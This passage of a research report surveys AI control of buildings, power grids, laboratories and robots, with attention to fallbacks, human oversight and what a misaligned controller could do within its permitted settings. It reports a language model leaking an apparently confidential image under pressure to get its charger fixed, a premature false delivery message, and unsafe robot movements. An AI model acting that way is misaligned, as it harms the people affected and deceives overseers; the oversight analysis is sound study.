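The reviewers kept 53 tests after removing those they considered unreliable. Average energy savings, weighted toward longer tests, were 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. Individual results ranged from a very slight increase in energy use to a 60% saving. The averages mostly reflect predictive control, so they are not good estimates of what reinforcement learning would save. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared the two directly in a home and found that predictive control did better once the researchers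 adjusted the savings for comfort.

### Why reported savings are often too high

Only 30 of the 104 papers contained a test that passed all the reviewers' checks. The checks addressed three weaknesses that each seemed to inflate the savings.

In 54 tests, researchers compared the real performance of the new controller with a simulation of the old one. Building models often have errors of 10 to 20%, about as large as the savings, and researchers can adjust the models by hand.

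Short tests can overstate savings because the building already holds heat. If a controller lets the rooms cool during a three-day test, warmth from the walls and floors replaces some of the heating, and the old controller has to reheat them after the test ends. In homes, reported cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

The third weakness is that some tests control only part of a building. In commercial buildings, these tests reported average energy savings of 27%, about twice the 13% from whole-building tests. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains the difference. If a controller lowers the temperature of one room in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heaters have to work harder. None of the 46 papers that tested only part of a commercial building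 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error is simple to calculate for one controlled zone beside one uncontrolled zone:

overestimate ÷ true saving = heat conductance to the neighbouring zone ÷ heat conductance to the outdoors

If heat passes through the inner walls twice as easily as through the outer walls, the reported saving is three times the true saving. A room with no outer walls saves nothing overall, even if it appears to. In a simulated five-day cold spell, the controlled quarter of a building seemed to save $1.83, but the whole building saved $0.62.

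A second simulation, in Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part*, covers a whole winter in a two-storey house with a predictive controller on the ground floor. With a heat pump and electricity prices that varied by time of day, the ground floor appeared to save $103, but the whole house saved $62. With a flat price, the ground floor appeared to save $83 and the whole house saved $29. The error was smaller under varying prices because much of the saving came from heating at cheaper times, which doesn't require a colder room.

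A controller can also affect machines it does not command. In the case with varying prices, the house's upstairs heating bill rose from $731 to $771, although an ordinary controller ran that floor. A count of connected devices would include only the downstairs heating.

### How many buildings?

Very few buildings are in trials, and commercial use also seems limited. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that predictive control has had little market adoption despite three decades of research. Each installation can take weeks or months of specialist work, which the paper calls a "PhD-in-the-loop". It also names several companies that sell such systems.

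One of those companies is BrainBox AI, a Canadian business that Trane bought in 2025. It has claimed to have its technology in thousands of buildings, but that figure may include sites where the owner has switched the AI off or uses it only for advice. A small shop also counts the same as an office tower.

The US Energy Information Administration estimated that the country had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, with 97 billion square feet of floor space. A vendor with 10,000 buildings, all in the United States, would have about one in 590 of the country's commercial buildings. Vendors would need about 59,000 to reach 1%.

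The share could be very different if measured by floor area. If those 10,000 buildings were shops of 10,000 square feet each, they would contain about 0.1% of the country's commercial floor space. A thousand towers of a million square feet each would contain about 1%. Neither share can be estimated precisely, but the share of commercial buildings under AI control is probably below 1%. The share of floor space could be higher, because large buildings are more likely to have the automation systems that a learned controller needs.

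Home thermostats could make up most of a count that included them, as robot vacuum cleaners would in a count of robots. Tens of millions of homes have smart thermostats. Many follow a schedule that the owner enters on a phone, but some models infer a schedule from how people have adjusted the temperature. These models meet the test for a learned controller, although each controls only one home's heating or cooling and anyone there can change the setting.

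### What the controller can do at most

A controller's permitted range shows how much harm it could do more clearly than its normal behaviour does. At one of the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the AI could set chilled water from about 4 to 11 °C and cooling-tower water from about 4 to 38 °C. It could also choose how many chillers, pumps and towers to run. A misaligned controller could use these settings to waste electricity or let the building become uncomfortably warm.

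The limits on temperature and flow would offer little protection against such a controller because they relied on its own predictions, but the building management system's safety checks did not depend on those predictions. The plant also returned to the conventional program if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, and either the researchers or the building management provider could switch the AI off manually. After that, only a person could restore AI control.

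The trials also tested this fallback dozens of times at each plant, because the controllers alternated daily for about three months and the plant went back to its ordinary program each time. Operators of a building that uses AI all year would have to schedule regular tests of the fallback.

Staff can also change the equipment by hand. During a wildfire, workers at a 60,000-square-foot office in California closed the outdoor air dampers to keep out smoke. Pritoni and colleagues report that researchers then had to add a "wildfire mode" so that the predictive controller could cool the building without fresh air. Occupants can set limits too. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a trial in an occupied home of a controller with a discomfort budget, measured in Kelvin-hours (degrees multiplied by hours). A room that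 is one degree too cold for two hours uses two Kelvin-hours.

AI control often has its largest effect on when a building uses energy. At a California university, a predictive controller managed a plant with a two-million-gallon tank of chilled water. By drawing on the tank, it cut the chilled-water load by about 80% between 5 and 9 pm on an example day. If many buildings did this at once, it would significantly affect the electricity grid, but the people inside might not notice.

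Stored heat gives people time to respond to a fault. In the simulated house, if the heating failed downstairs, the temperature there would take more than six hours to fall about two-thirds of the way to its new level. Data centre operators have much less time, because the computers produce a lot of heat in a small space. During the British heatwave of July 2022, conventional cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down some of their equipment in London, interrupting customers' services.

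## How much of the electricity grid does AI control?

Automatic programs have run much of the electricity grid for decades, but very few of them are learned controllers. Trained models mostly forecast demand, help trade battery output and schedule electric car charging. The largest published figures for AI control of electricity come from companies that coordinate batteries and cars. These figures usually measure how much equipment the software could reach, which is far more than it uses on a typical day.

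### How a grid is run

Supply has to match demand from moment to moment because the wires store almost no electricity. When demand is higher than supply, generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Operators decide in advance how much each power plant should produce, a process called dispatch, and faster automatic controls correct the remaining imbalance.

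Dispatch is an optimisation problem. In simplified form, a program solves this:

minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ

subject to Σ gᵢ = D, and |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line

Here gᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour and D is total demand. The power flowing through line l is fₗ, and Fₗ is the most that the line can safely carry. Each plant also has a minimum and maximum output.

Suppose a city needs 400 megawatts (MW). A plant outside the city can produce up to 500 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and one inside can produce up to 300 MW at $50. If the power line into the city had no limit, the cheap plant would supply everything for $8,000 an hour. But if the line can carry only 300 MW, the cheap plant produces 300 MW and the expensive one produces 100 MW, at a total cost of $11,000 an hour. One more megawatt-hour would then cost $50 in the city and $20 outside it. Grid operators in much of the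 United States use these local costs as electricity prices.

A real grid has thousands of lines, and power spreads across all available paths. Dispatch programs approximate the flow on each line as a weighted sum of the plants' outputs, so the problem keeps the same form. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, solves it every five minutes. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units with a combined capacity of 142.6 gigawatts (GW), according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

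Dispatch programs use linear programming, a mathematical method that dates from the 1940s. Nobody trains these programs, and anyone with the same data on costs, demand and line limits can check their answers, so they don't meet the test for a learned controller. They would count as AI only under the broad definition that CISA and ASD's ACSC use.

The faster controls are just as conventional. Many generators have a governor, a device that raises output when frequency falls:

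extra output = (plant capacity ÷ R) × (fall in frequency ÷ normal frequency)

Engineers choose the constant R, which is often 5%. At that setting, a 500 MW plant adds 10 MW within seconds if the frequency falls from 60 to 59.94 hertz. A central program then sends the plants new targets every few seconds until the frequency returns to normal.

Protective relays work even faster. They measure current and voltage, and can open a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second of a fault. Relays are the grid's safety interlocks, but they protect equipment, sometimes in ways that leave customers without power. In the North American blackout of 2003, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines, which pushed more power onto other lines until relays disconnected those too.

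### Forecasts and advice

Learned models affect dispatch mainly through the demand figure, D. If a model forecast 380 MW for the city when demand was actually 400 MW, the dispatch program would schedule too little power and the frequency controls would have to make up the missing 20 MW. Utilities began using neural networks to forecast demand in the 1990s, and wind and solar farms have since made it necessary to forecast supply too.

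A forecast is advisory if an operator reviews it before using it. If it goes straight into the dispatch program, it has weak supervisory control, because it changes the plants' targets without anyone's approval. But it can't determine which plant runs, and the dispatch program still applies the line limits. Operators also keep plants in reserve because forecasts have always been wrong some of the time.

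In August 2025, ERCOT listed only two current uses of machine learning in its own work. One tool forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The other flags unusual market prices. ERCOT described better dispatch and real-time recommendations for its operators as possible future uses. Its list does not cover software that battery owners and traders run.

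AI's role is similar elsewhere. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 brochure from an international association of grid engineers, lists forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support as uses for grid operators. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI that could suggest how to cut power during a wildfire or keep it flowing during a hurricane. The tests take place in the laboratory's own operating centre. A researcher at the laboratory wants the tools to "augment human oversight", according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

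Other research concerns planning. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory has developed models trained on grid voltages, power and frequency. A new data centre needs studies before it can connect to the grid, and these now take months or years. Hamann claims the models can finish them in minutes. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes this work as part of a federal programme with 278 projects. A mistake in such a study could lead a utility to approve an unsafe connection, but the models don't operate any equipment.

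### Battery trading

Learned models can affect the grid more directly through large batteries. Hilotin's *Battery boom is here* reports that batteries supplied 12.3 GW in California at 7 pm on 29 March 2026, or 42.8% of demand. Demand that spring evening was only about 29 GW. The same output would be less than a quarter of the roughly 52 GW peak on the state's main grid in September 2022.

A battery owner makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Software predicts prices for the coming hours, plans when to charge and discharge, and submits offers to the market. The grid operator's dispatch program accepts or rejects the offers, and a conventional controller in the battery delivers the agreed power. A trained model often forecasts the prices. If the model also chooses the offers and no trader approves them, it has supervisory control.

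Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW for four hours, and its model wrongly predicts that prices will peak at 4 pm instead of 7 pm. The battery will be empty by 8 pm, when the grid may need it most. One such mistake hardly matters, but many batteries that use the same model could run out too early on the same evening.

Some platforms are large enough for this to be a concern. Kraken, a British company that grew out of the electricity supplier Octopus Energy, sells software to utilities. Kraken (2025) claims to power "around half of the UK's grid-scale batteries", working with utilities, energy suppliers and traders. It doesn't say how often its software chooses the trades rather than carrying out a trader's decision. Its services also vary by customer. For Pure Energie, a Dutch company, Kraken is to handle trading during the day, correct imbalances between forecast and actual supply, and cut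 back generation when necessary. The contract starts with 20 sites.

California's 12.3 GW is the total output of all the batteries discharging at that moment. No public record shows which owners used a learned model to make their offers, so the total can't be counted as AI-controlled.

### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large group of small batteries, chargers and appliances that software coordinates to act like a single power plant on the grid. Suppose 1,000 drivers plug in their cars at 6 pm, and each car needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW) before 7 am. If all the cars start at once, they draw 7 megawatts (MW) during the evening peak, but the software can reduce this to an average of about 1.6 MW by spreading the charging over the 13 hours.

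The software can have different degrees of control over devices in the same home. Changing a thermostat's target temperature is supervisory control, while switching a car charger on or off is direct control. Owners usually agree to this when they enrol, and many can override it, for example to charge the car immediately. The software may not be a learned controller, however. For example, a trained model could predict when each driver will leave in the morning, while an ordinary optimisation program schedules the charging.

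Kraken's published totals vary widely depending on what they include. In July 2025 Kraken reported more than 500,000 home devices with a combined power of 2 GW, but also said it managed over 40 GW, including offshore wind farms. By December it claimed 5.7 GW of "controllable capacity". Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) divides this into 2.5 GW of home devices and 3.2 GW of grid-scale batteries and generation.

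The July figures come to about 4 kW per device. A home car charger often draws 7 kW and a heat pump less, so the 2 GW is probably the combined rating of the equipment. Much of that equipment would be idle at any moment, and software can't reduce the demand of a car that isn't charging.

In a November 2026 announcement with Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, Kraken said its platform shifts more than 15 gigawatt-hours of generation and consumption a day. This gives a better idea of actual use than the 5.7 GW Kraken had reported almost a year earlier. It averages about 0.6 GW around the clock, or 11% of the earlier figure. No platform could reach 100%, because batteries have to recharge and cars need only a few hours of charging. Kraken's comparison of its 5.7 GW with Europe's largest coal plant is misleading because a coal plant can run at high output all day.

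Kraken says that AI coordinates the devices, but its announcements don't distinguish trained models from conventional optimisation. The German company 1KOMMA5° doesn't make this distinction either for its platform, Heartbeat AI. The company says it has connected 1 GW of batteries, heat pumps, cars and solar systems, according to pv magazine Australia's *1KOMMA5° achieves 1 GW of shiftable load with its virtual power plant* (2026), but it doesn't say how much of that capacity it has shifted at one time.

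### Enrolled and dispatched capacity

During a heatwave in California on 9 September 2026, Tesla and the solar company Sunrun discharged more than 580 MW from home batteries over three hours in the evening. *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) calls this the largest dispatch of a virtual power plant on record. About 110,000 Tesla Powerwalls provided 517 MW, and more than 30,000 other batteries provided the rest.

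That works out at 4.7 kW per Powerwall. A full Powerwall stores about 13.5 kWh, so it can average at most 4.5 kW over three hours. The 580 MW was therefore probably the evening's peak, not its average.

People and simple rules decided when to use these batteries. One state programme used them because the next day's electricity price had passed $200 per megawatt-hour. In another, the utility PG&E asked for them. The companies' software then sent instructions to about 140,000 batteries, but a fixed instruction to discharge from a set time would have been enough. The event shows how much equipment two companies can operate at once, but it is weak evidence of how much of it a learned model controls.

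The record dispatch equals about 1.1% of California's 2022 peak. Figures for enrolled or planned capacity are much larger.

The research firm Ohm Analytics counted over 38 GW enrolled in virtual power plants in the United States at the end of 2025 (pv magazine USA, *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity*, 2026). That is about 5% of the country's peak demand, which was roughly 759 GW in July 2025. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, puts the 2026 total for North America at 47.2 GW (T&D World, *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW*). Tesla, Sunrun and the energy company Renew Home have agreed to supply more than 16 GW to utilities and data-centre companies (Bonner, *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*, 2026). Google is expanding a virtual power plant to more than 1 GW in PJM, the grid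 that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states (Howland, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*, 2026).

| Capacity | Where | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 47.2 GW | North America | Total flexible capacity in virtual power plants, 2026 |
| Over 38 GW | United States | Capacity enrolled by the end of 2025 |
| More than 16 GW | United States | Capacity that three companies plan to supply |
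| 5.7 GW | Several countries | Capacity that Kraken says it can control |
| More than 1 GW | PJM | Google's expanded plant |
| 580 MW | California | Power that home batteries delivered on one evening |

Only about a third of the 38 GW is in homes. Most of the rest belongs to businesses, and a factory can take part by having a worker turn off a furnace when a message arrives. Pilot programmes without permanent funding make up 45% of the virtual power plants that Ohm Analytics counted. Utilities also define flexibility broadly. Portland General Electric reports about 600 MW of customer and distributed resources, but its programmes include rebates and time-of-day prices, which leave customers to decide whether to use less.

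Payments for reducing demand can also grow without customers adjusting much more equipment. Howland reports that revenue from reducing demand in PJM rose by 240% in a year, to $523.6 million in 2025. Emergency programmes accounted for 88% of that revenue, and they pay customers largely for being ready to cut their use in a shortage.

Many home batteries don't belong to any virtual power plant. Households had installed 200,000 under an Australian government programme by the end of January 2026, according to pv magazine Australia's *Q4 2025 a landmark period for household and grid-scale energy storage* (2026). During a heatwave that December, an operator coordinated just over 7,000 home batteries. Parkinson (2026), in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*, describes this as the biggest deployment to date, presumably meaning in Australia. That is 3.5% of January's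 total, and households have probably installed many more since. In the United States, "almost none" of the home batteries, cars and thermostats that could help the grid are coordinated, according to Volts' *Can distributed energy work around American utilities?*

A small share of peak demand could still cause trouble if it changed suddenly. Large grids typically hold enough fast reserve, often between 1 and 3 GW, to survive losing their biggest plant or power line. A faulty update that started 2 GW of chargers on one grid in the same second could use up much of that reserve. Batteries can cause a bigger swing for their size, because one that switches from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW. Kraken's devices are spread over several grids, which reduces the danger.

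Limits inside the devices can help too. In Great Britain, regulations require new home chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes, before most scheduled changes so that thousands don't switch at once. The delay is built into the charger, so it can still work when the platform sends a bad schedule.

### Experiments with learned grid operation

Researchers have also trained programs to do a control-room operator's job, but the best-known tests took place in simulation. Learning to Run a Power Network was an annual competition from 2019 to 2023. Each program had to keep a simulated grid working as demand changed and lines overloaded. It could switch lines on and off or change how they connected inside a substation, which reroutes power without paying a plant to change its output.

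*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested several of the competition's methods on a small grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. A complete run represented 28 days in 8,064 five-minute steps. Each program's score is the average share of those steps it completed before the grid failed.

| Method | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|
| Taking no action | 10.5% |
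| DQN, a basic learning method | 1.1% |
| PPO, another learning method, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| PPO changing the connections | 40.3% |
| An improved PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| A planning method based on AlphaZero | 98.4% |

The worst program did worse than doing nothing. The best was based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It left the grid alone until a line reached 98% of its limit. It then simulated possible actions and their consequences over later steps, up to 250 times, before choosing one. It did best with a reward that depended only on whether the grid survived.

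A score of 98.4% would be poor for a real grid. If the failed runs broke down halfway through on average, about one simulated month in 32 would end in a blackout. The score is also inflated, because it averages the best results from four rounds of training. The small grid had only 203 distinct actions available, while a national network has thousands of connection points.

Hand-written rules were important throughout the series. Programs that used no reinforcement learning took several top-three places, and later entrants adopted the rule of acting only when a line is close to its limit.

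Researchers have kept using shared benchmarks since the last competition. *RL2Grid* (2025) tested common reinforcement-learning methods on simulated grids and found that they performed poorly even at the easiest level of the 14-substation grid. Zetto and colleagues got a better result, but they used a planning method and tuned it more carefully, so the two findings don't conflict. Neither study put a learned controller in charge of a real transmission grid.

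### Official guidance on human oversight

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their joint guidance on 3 December 2025 with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general, including power grids. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision (a "human in the loop").

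They warn most firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can produce plausible but false information that could lead an operator to damage equipment or create a dangerous situation. They expect companies to use such models mainly on the business side, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. Some local controllers already run small trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

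If an AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest handling them through the plant's existing procedures for approving changes. If it controls equipment, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so they recommend safety thresholds or separate sensors that prompt a person to step in. They also say owners should be able to disable the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an employee's.

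Some of this advice is hard to apply to a virtual power plant. The agencies prefer systems that send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the equipment's network. That suits forecasting, but a virtual power plant has to send commands to its devices. A person couldn't approve 140,000 battery instructions one at a time, but could approve the whole event and its limits, as PG&E did when it requested its share of the California dispatch. Kraken describes a similar arrangement, in which its AI agents trigger "approved actions within the guardrails each utility sets". The protection this gives depends on how narrow those limits are, and Kraken's announcement doesn't specify them.

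The guidance is not legally binding, and the electricity industry is still working out common standards. In August 2026 the research institute EPRI began a project to define levels of AI autonomy, likely failures and suitable safeguards for utilities. More than 25 organisations have joined, including PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

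## Which machines do general-purpose AI models operate?

Nearly all the AI-run machines described so far use narrow systems, which their developers trained for one kind of job. The networks that run a cooling plant can output only settings such as temperatures and flow rates. They cannot read an email, hire a contractor or work out who might switch them off. Waymo's driving software handles much more varied situations, but it can only control how a car drives. A narrow system can still do serious damage if it malfunctions or an intruder takes control of it.

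Worries about misaligned AI mainly concern general-purpose models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. A single model can write software, read a manual, send messages and follow a plan through many steps. If it had aims of its own, it could pursue them through any machine or account it could reach. The machines that such models operate therefore need to be counted separately from robotaxis and chillers.

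### Four ways to reach a machine

A general-purpose model mostly produces text, so something has to turn its output into movement. The model can write a program for the machine or send commands to the machine's existing control interface. It can also choose high-level steps, such as "pick up the cup", for another controller to carry out. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, can produce the movements itself from camera images and instructions.

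| Route | What the model produces | What carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A program | The machine's own software | Robot dog, Mars rover |
| Control interface | Commands or settings | The existing control system | Automated laboratory |
| High-level steps | The next step of a task | A lower-level controller | Wheeled household robot |
| Vision-language-action model | Positions for the joints or hand | A simple controller at each joint | Arms that fold laundry |

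AI control is easiest to miss in a count when a model writes the machine's code. If the program uses fixed rules and the model then disconnects, the machine has a conventional controller, and an inventory would list no AI even though AI determined how the machine behaves.

Companies also combine the routes. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them interpret tasks and track progress. Elon Musk has described the language model Grok as a future coordinator for Tesla's humanoids.

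### A robot dog

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested the code-writing route in August 2025. It randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

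Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors. Some of the information online about this was wrong, and the team without Claude needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

The model used in that experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on most of the same tasks without human programmers. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had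 taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

Each human time comes from one team on one day, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The gap is still large enough to show that a general-purpose model can connect to an off-the-shelf robot and write working control software in minutes. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

Claude still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could. The tasks also didn't require Claude to work out how the dog should move its legs, which is a much harder problem.

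### A drive on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude in a similar way to plan routes for the Perseverance rover. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human planners normally mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation system steers around obstacles between them.

*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026) describes drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, both using waypoints generated by Claude. The model analysed orbital photographs and slope data, joined ten-metre segments into a path and revised its draft. It then wrote the commands in the rover's specialised programming language.

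NASA's announcement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" describes only Claude's draft. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly in one narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route there more precisely. They also ran the plans through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables.

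Claude therefore had advisory control. The review was especially important because the signal delay would have prevented anyone from stopping the rover quickly once it began to drive. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

### An automated laboratory

GPT-5 had more authority in a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Its job was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open cells and other chemicals. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another.

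Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed the contents of plates with 384 small wells. A typical plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, and the remaining wells were for comparison samples. GPT-5 sent each design as a data file to a program that checked the layout, volumes and ingredients. Ginkgo's software converted the valid designs into instructions for the laboratory's robots, which mixed the samples, incubated them and measured the protein. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

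GPT-5 had supervisory control, because it decided what went into each well and conventional software moved the robots. People mainly prepared materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. The best mixture made the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Sources differ on the number of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480 plates, but their figures for the individual rounds add up to only 28,008. Even the lowest figure implies that GPT-5 chose the contents of more than 100,000 wells.

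The lower cost can't be credited to GPT-5 alone. After the third round, staff changed the DNA design and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The 40% figure comes from tests in small tubes, which staff handled by hand.

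The checking program made sure that the robots could carry out a design, but it could still approve a harmful experiment. People controlled the list of available ingredients, which made it a stronger limit. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additions, and staff obtained those they could buy. A laboratory with a broader stock of chemicals would need a separate check on what the experiments were meant to make.

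### Planning for a household robot

Homes are harder for robots than laboratories because nobody has arranged them for a machine. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a robot through the steps of delivering butter in a home or office. The researchers used a small wheeled robot without arms so that a model's score would depend on its decisions and not on how well the robot could grip. The model could exchange messages with people and tell the robot to drive, turn, take photographs or go to a point on a map. Conventional navigation software handled obstacles.

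The benchmark had six tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the one with butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
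| Wait until someone takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model made only 30 attempts, so small differences between them could easily be luck. The gap between models and people is much clearer. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take the butter. All these models date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect current models.

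Some failures could have hurt someone. One robot drove off a staircase when the model moved it closer to take a photograph and warn people about the stairs. A version of Gemini with extra training for robotics scored 27%, lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that training did not give it better practical judgement.

The researchers also pressured Claude Opus 4.1 by making it appear that its battery was running out and its charger was broken. They offered to fix the charger in exchange for an image of a laptop screen showing a confidential document. Claude sent the image, though it may not have recognized the document as confidential.

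### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can control a robot's arms without a separate program for each movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the American company Physical Intelligence. Most of the model began as Gemma 3, a Google model that interprets text and images. A smaller network, called the action expert, produces the movements.

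Physical Intelligence trained the model by imitation, as Amazon trained DeepFleet's robot-centric model. Physical Intelligence's model learned to predict the short series of commands that came next in recorded examples, given recent camera images, joint positions and an instruction.

If half the robots in the data reached around the left side of a box and half around the right, a model that averaged the examples would produce a path straight into the box. The action expert avoids this by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into one complete movement, which can go around either side.

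When π0.7 opens a fridge, it receives the overall task and the next step, such as "open the fridge door". Another model can also generate a picture of the open door as a target. π0.7 then produces a short series of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the cycle repeats with new camera images. Most of the robots receive 50 commands a second. A conventional controller, like PID but without the integral term, moves each joint to its commanded position.

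The training data include failed attempts, which a robot would normally learn to imitate. People marked mistakes and rated attempts from 1 to 5 so the model could learn to tell good attempts from bad ones. A user can then ask the model for a fast attempt with the highest rating and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It also folded shirts with a pair of large arms that the company had no laundry data for. It made about as much progress as ten experienced human operators who were folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

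The model needed more help with some unfamiliar tasks. For example, it followed a person's spoken step-by-step instructions to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. The researchers then trained another model on such instructions to choose the steps, and the robots did almost as well without live coaching.

Reliability still varies widely by task. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's earlier models successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items such as jeans. The average was about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included using a key. Even at a 95% success rate, a robot would fold 20 shirts without a failure only about a third of the time.

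Dyna Robotics has stronger evidence from commercial work. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The company also reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten customers over three months. But towels and napkins are much more uniform than a family's laundry. Of the 11 tasks in Rivière and Denain's review that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached full commercial use by February 2026, and it relied on purpose-built systems.

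π0.7 is a general-purpose model in the sense that it can do many jobs with different robots. But it produces only short movements and depends on a person or another model to plan a long task, so it is less worrying on its own than a language model that can form long plans. Its ability to follow instructions could still make it useful to a misaligned planner. In one test, the researchers told it to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had learned, and it did so much more successfully than earlier models.

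### GPT-6 Astra's robot tests

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (preprint, October 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can both plan tasks and specify movements. The researchers tested it on 12 benchmarks without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Where recorded demonstrations were available, Astra first used them to prepare notes, example movements and short programs. During a test, it analyzed the camera images, chose one or more actions and checked the result.

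Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which tests robotic hands. In both cases, it could take up to ten times the normal number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, so it would have scored about 27% under the standard limit. Demonstrations also raised the success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, without any extra steps.

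The researchers also paired Astra with π0.5, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence. Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed before the robot made them. This worked much better than using either π0.5 or Astra without such checks, but frequent reviews were expensive. Astra also controlled robots better when it chose where the hand should go than when it set every joint angle.

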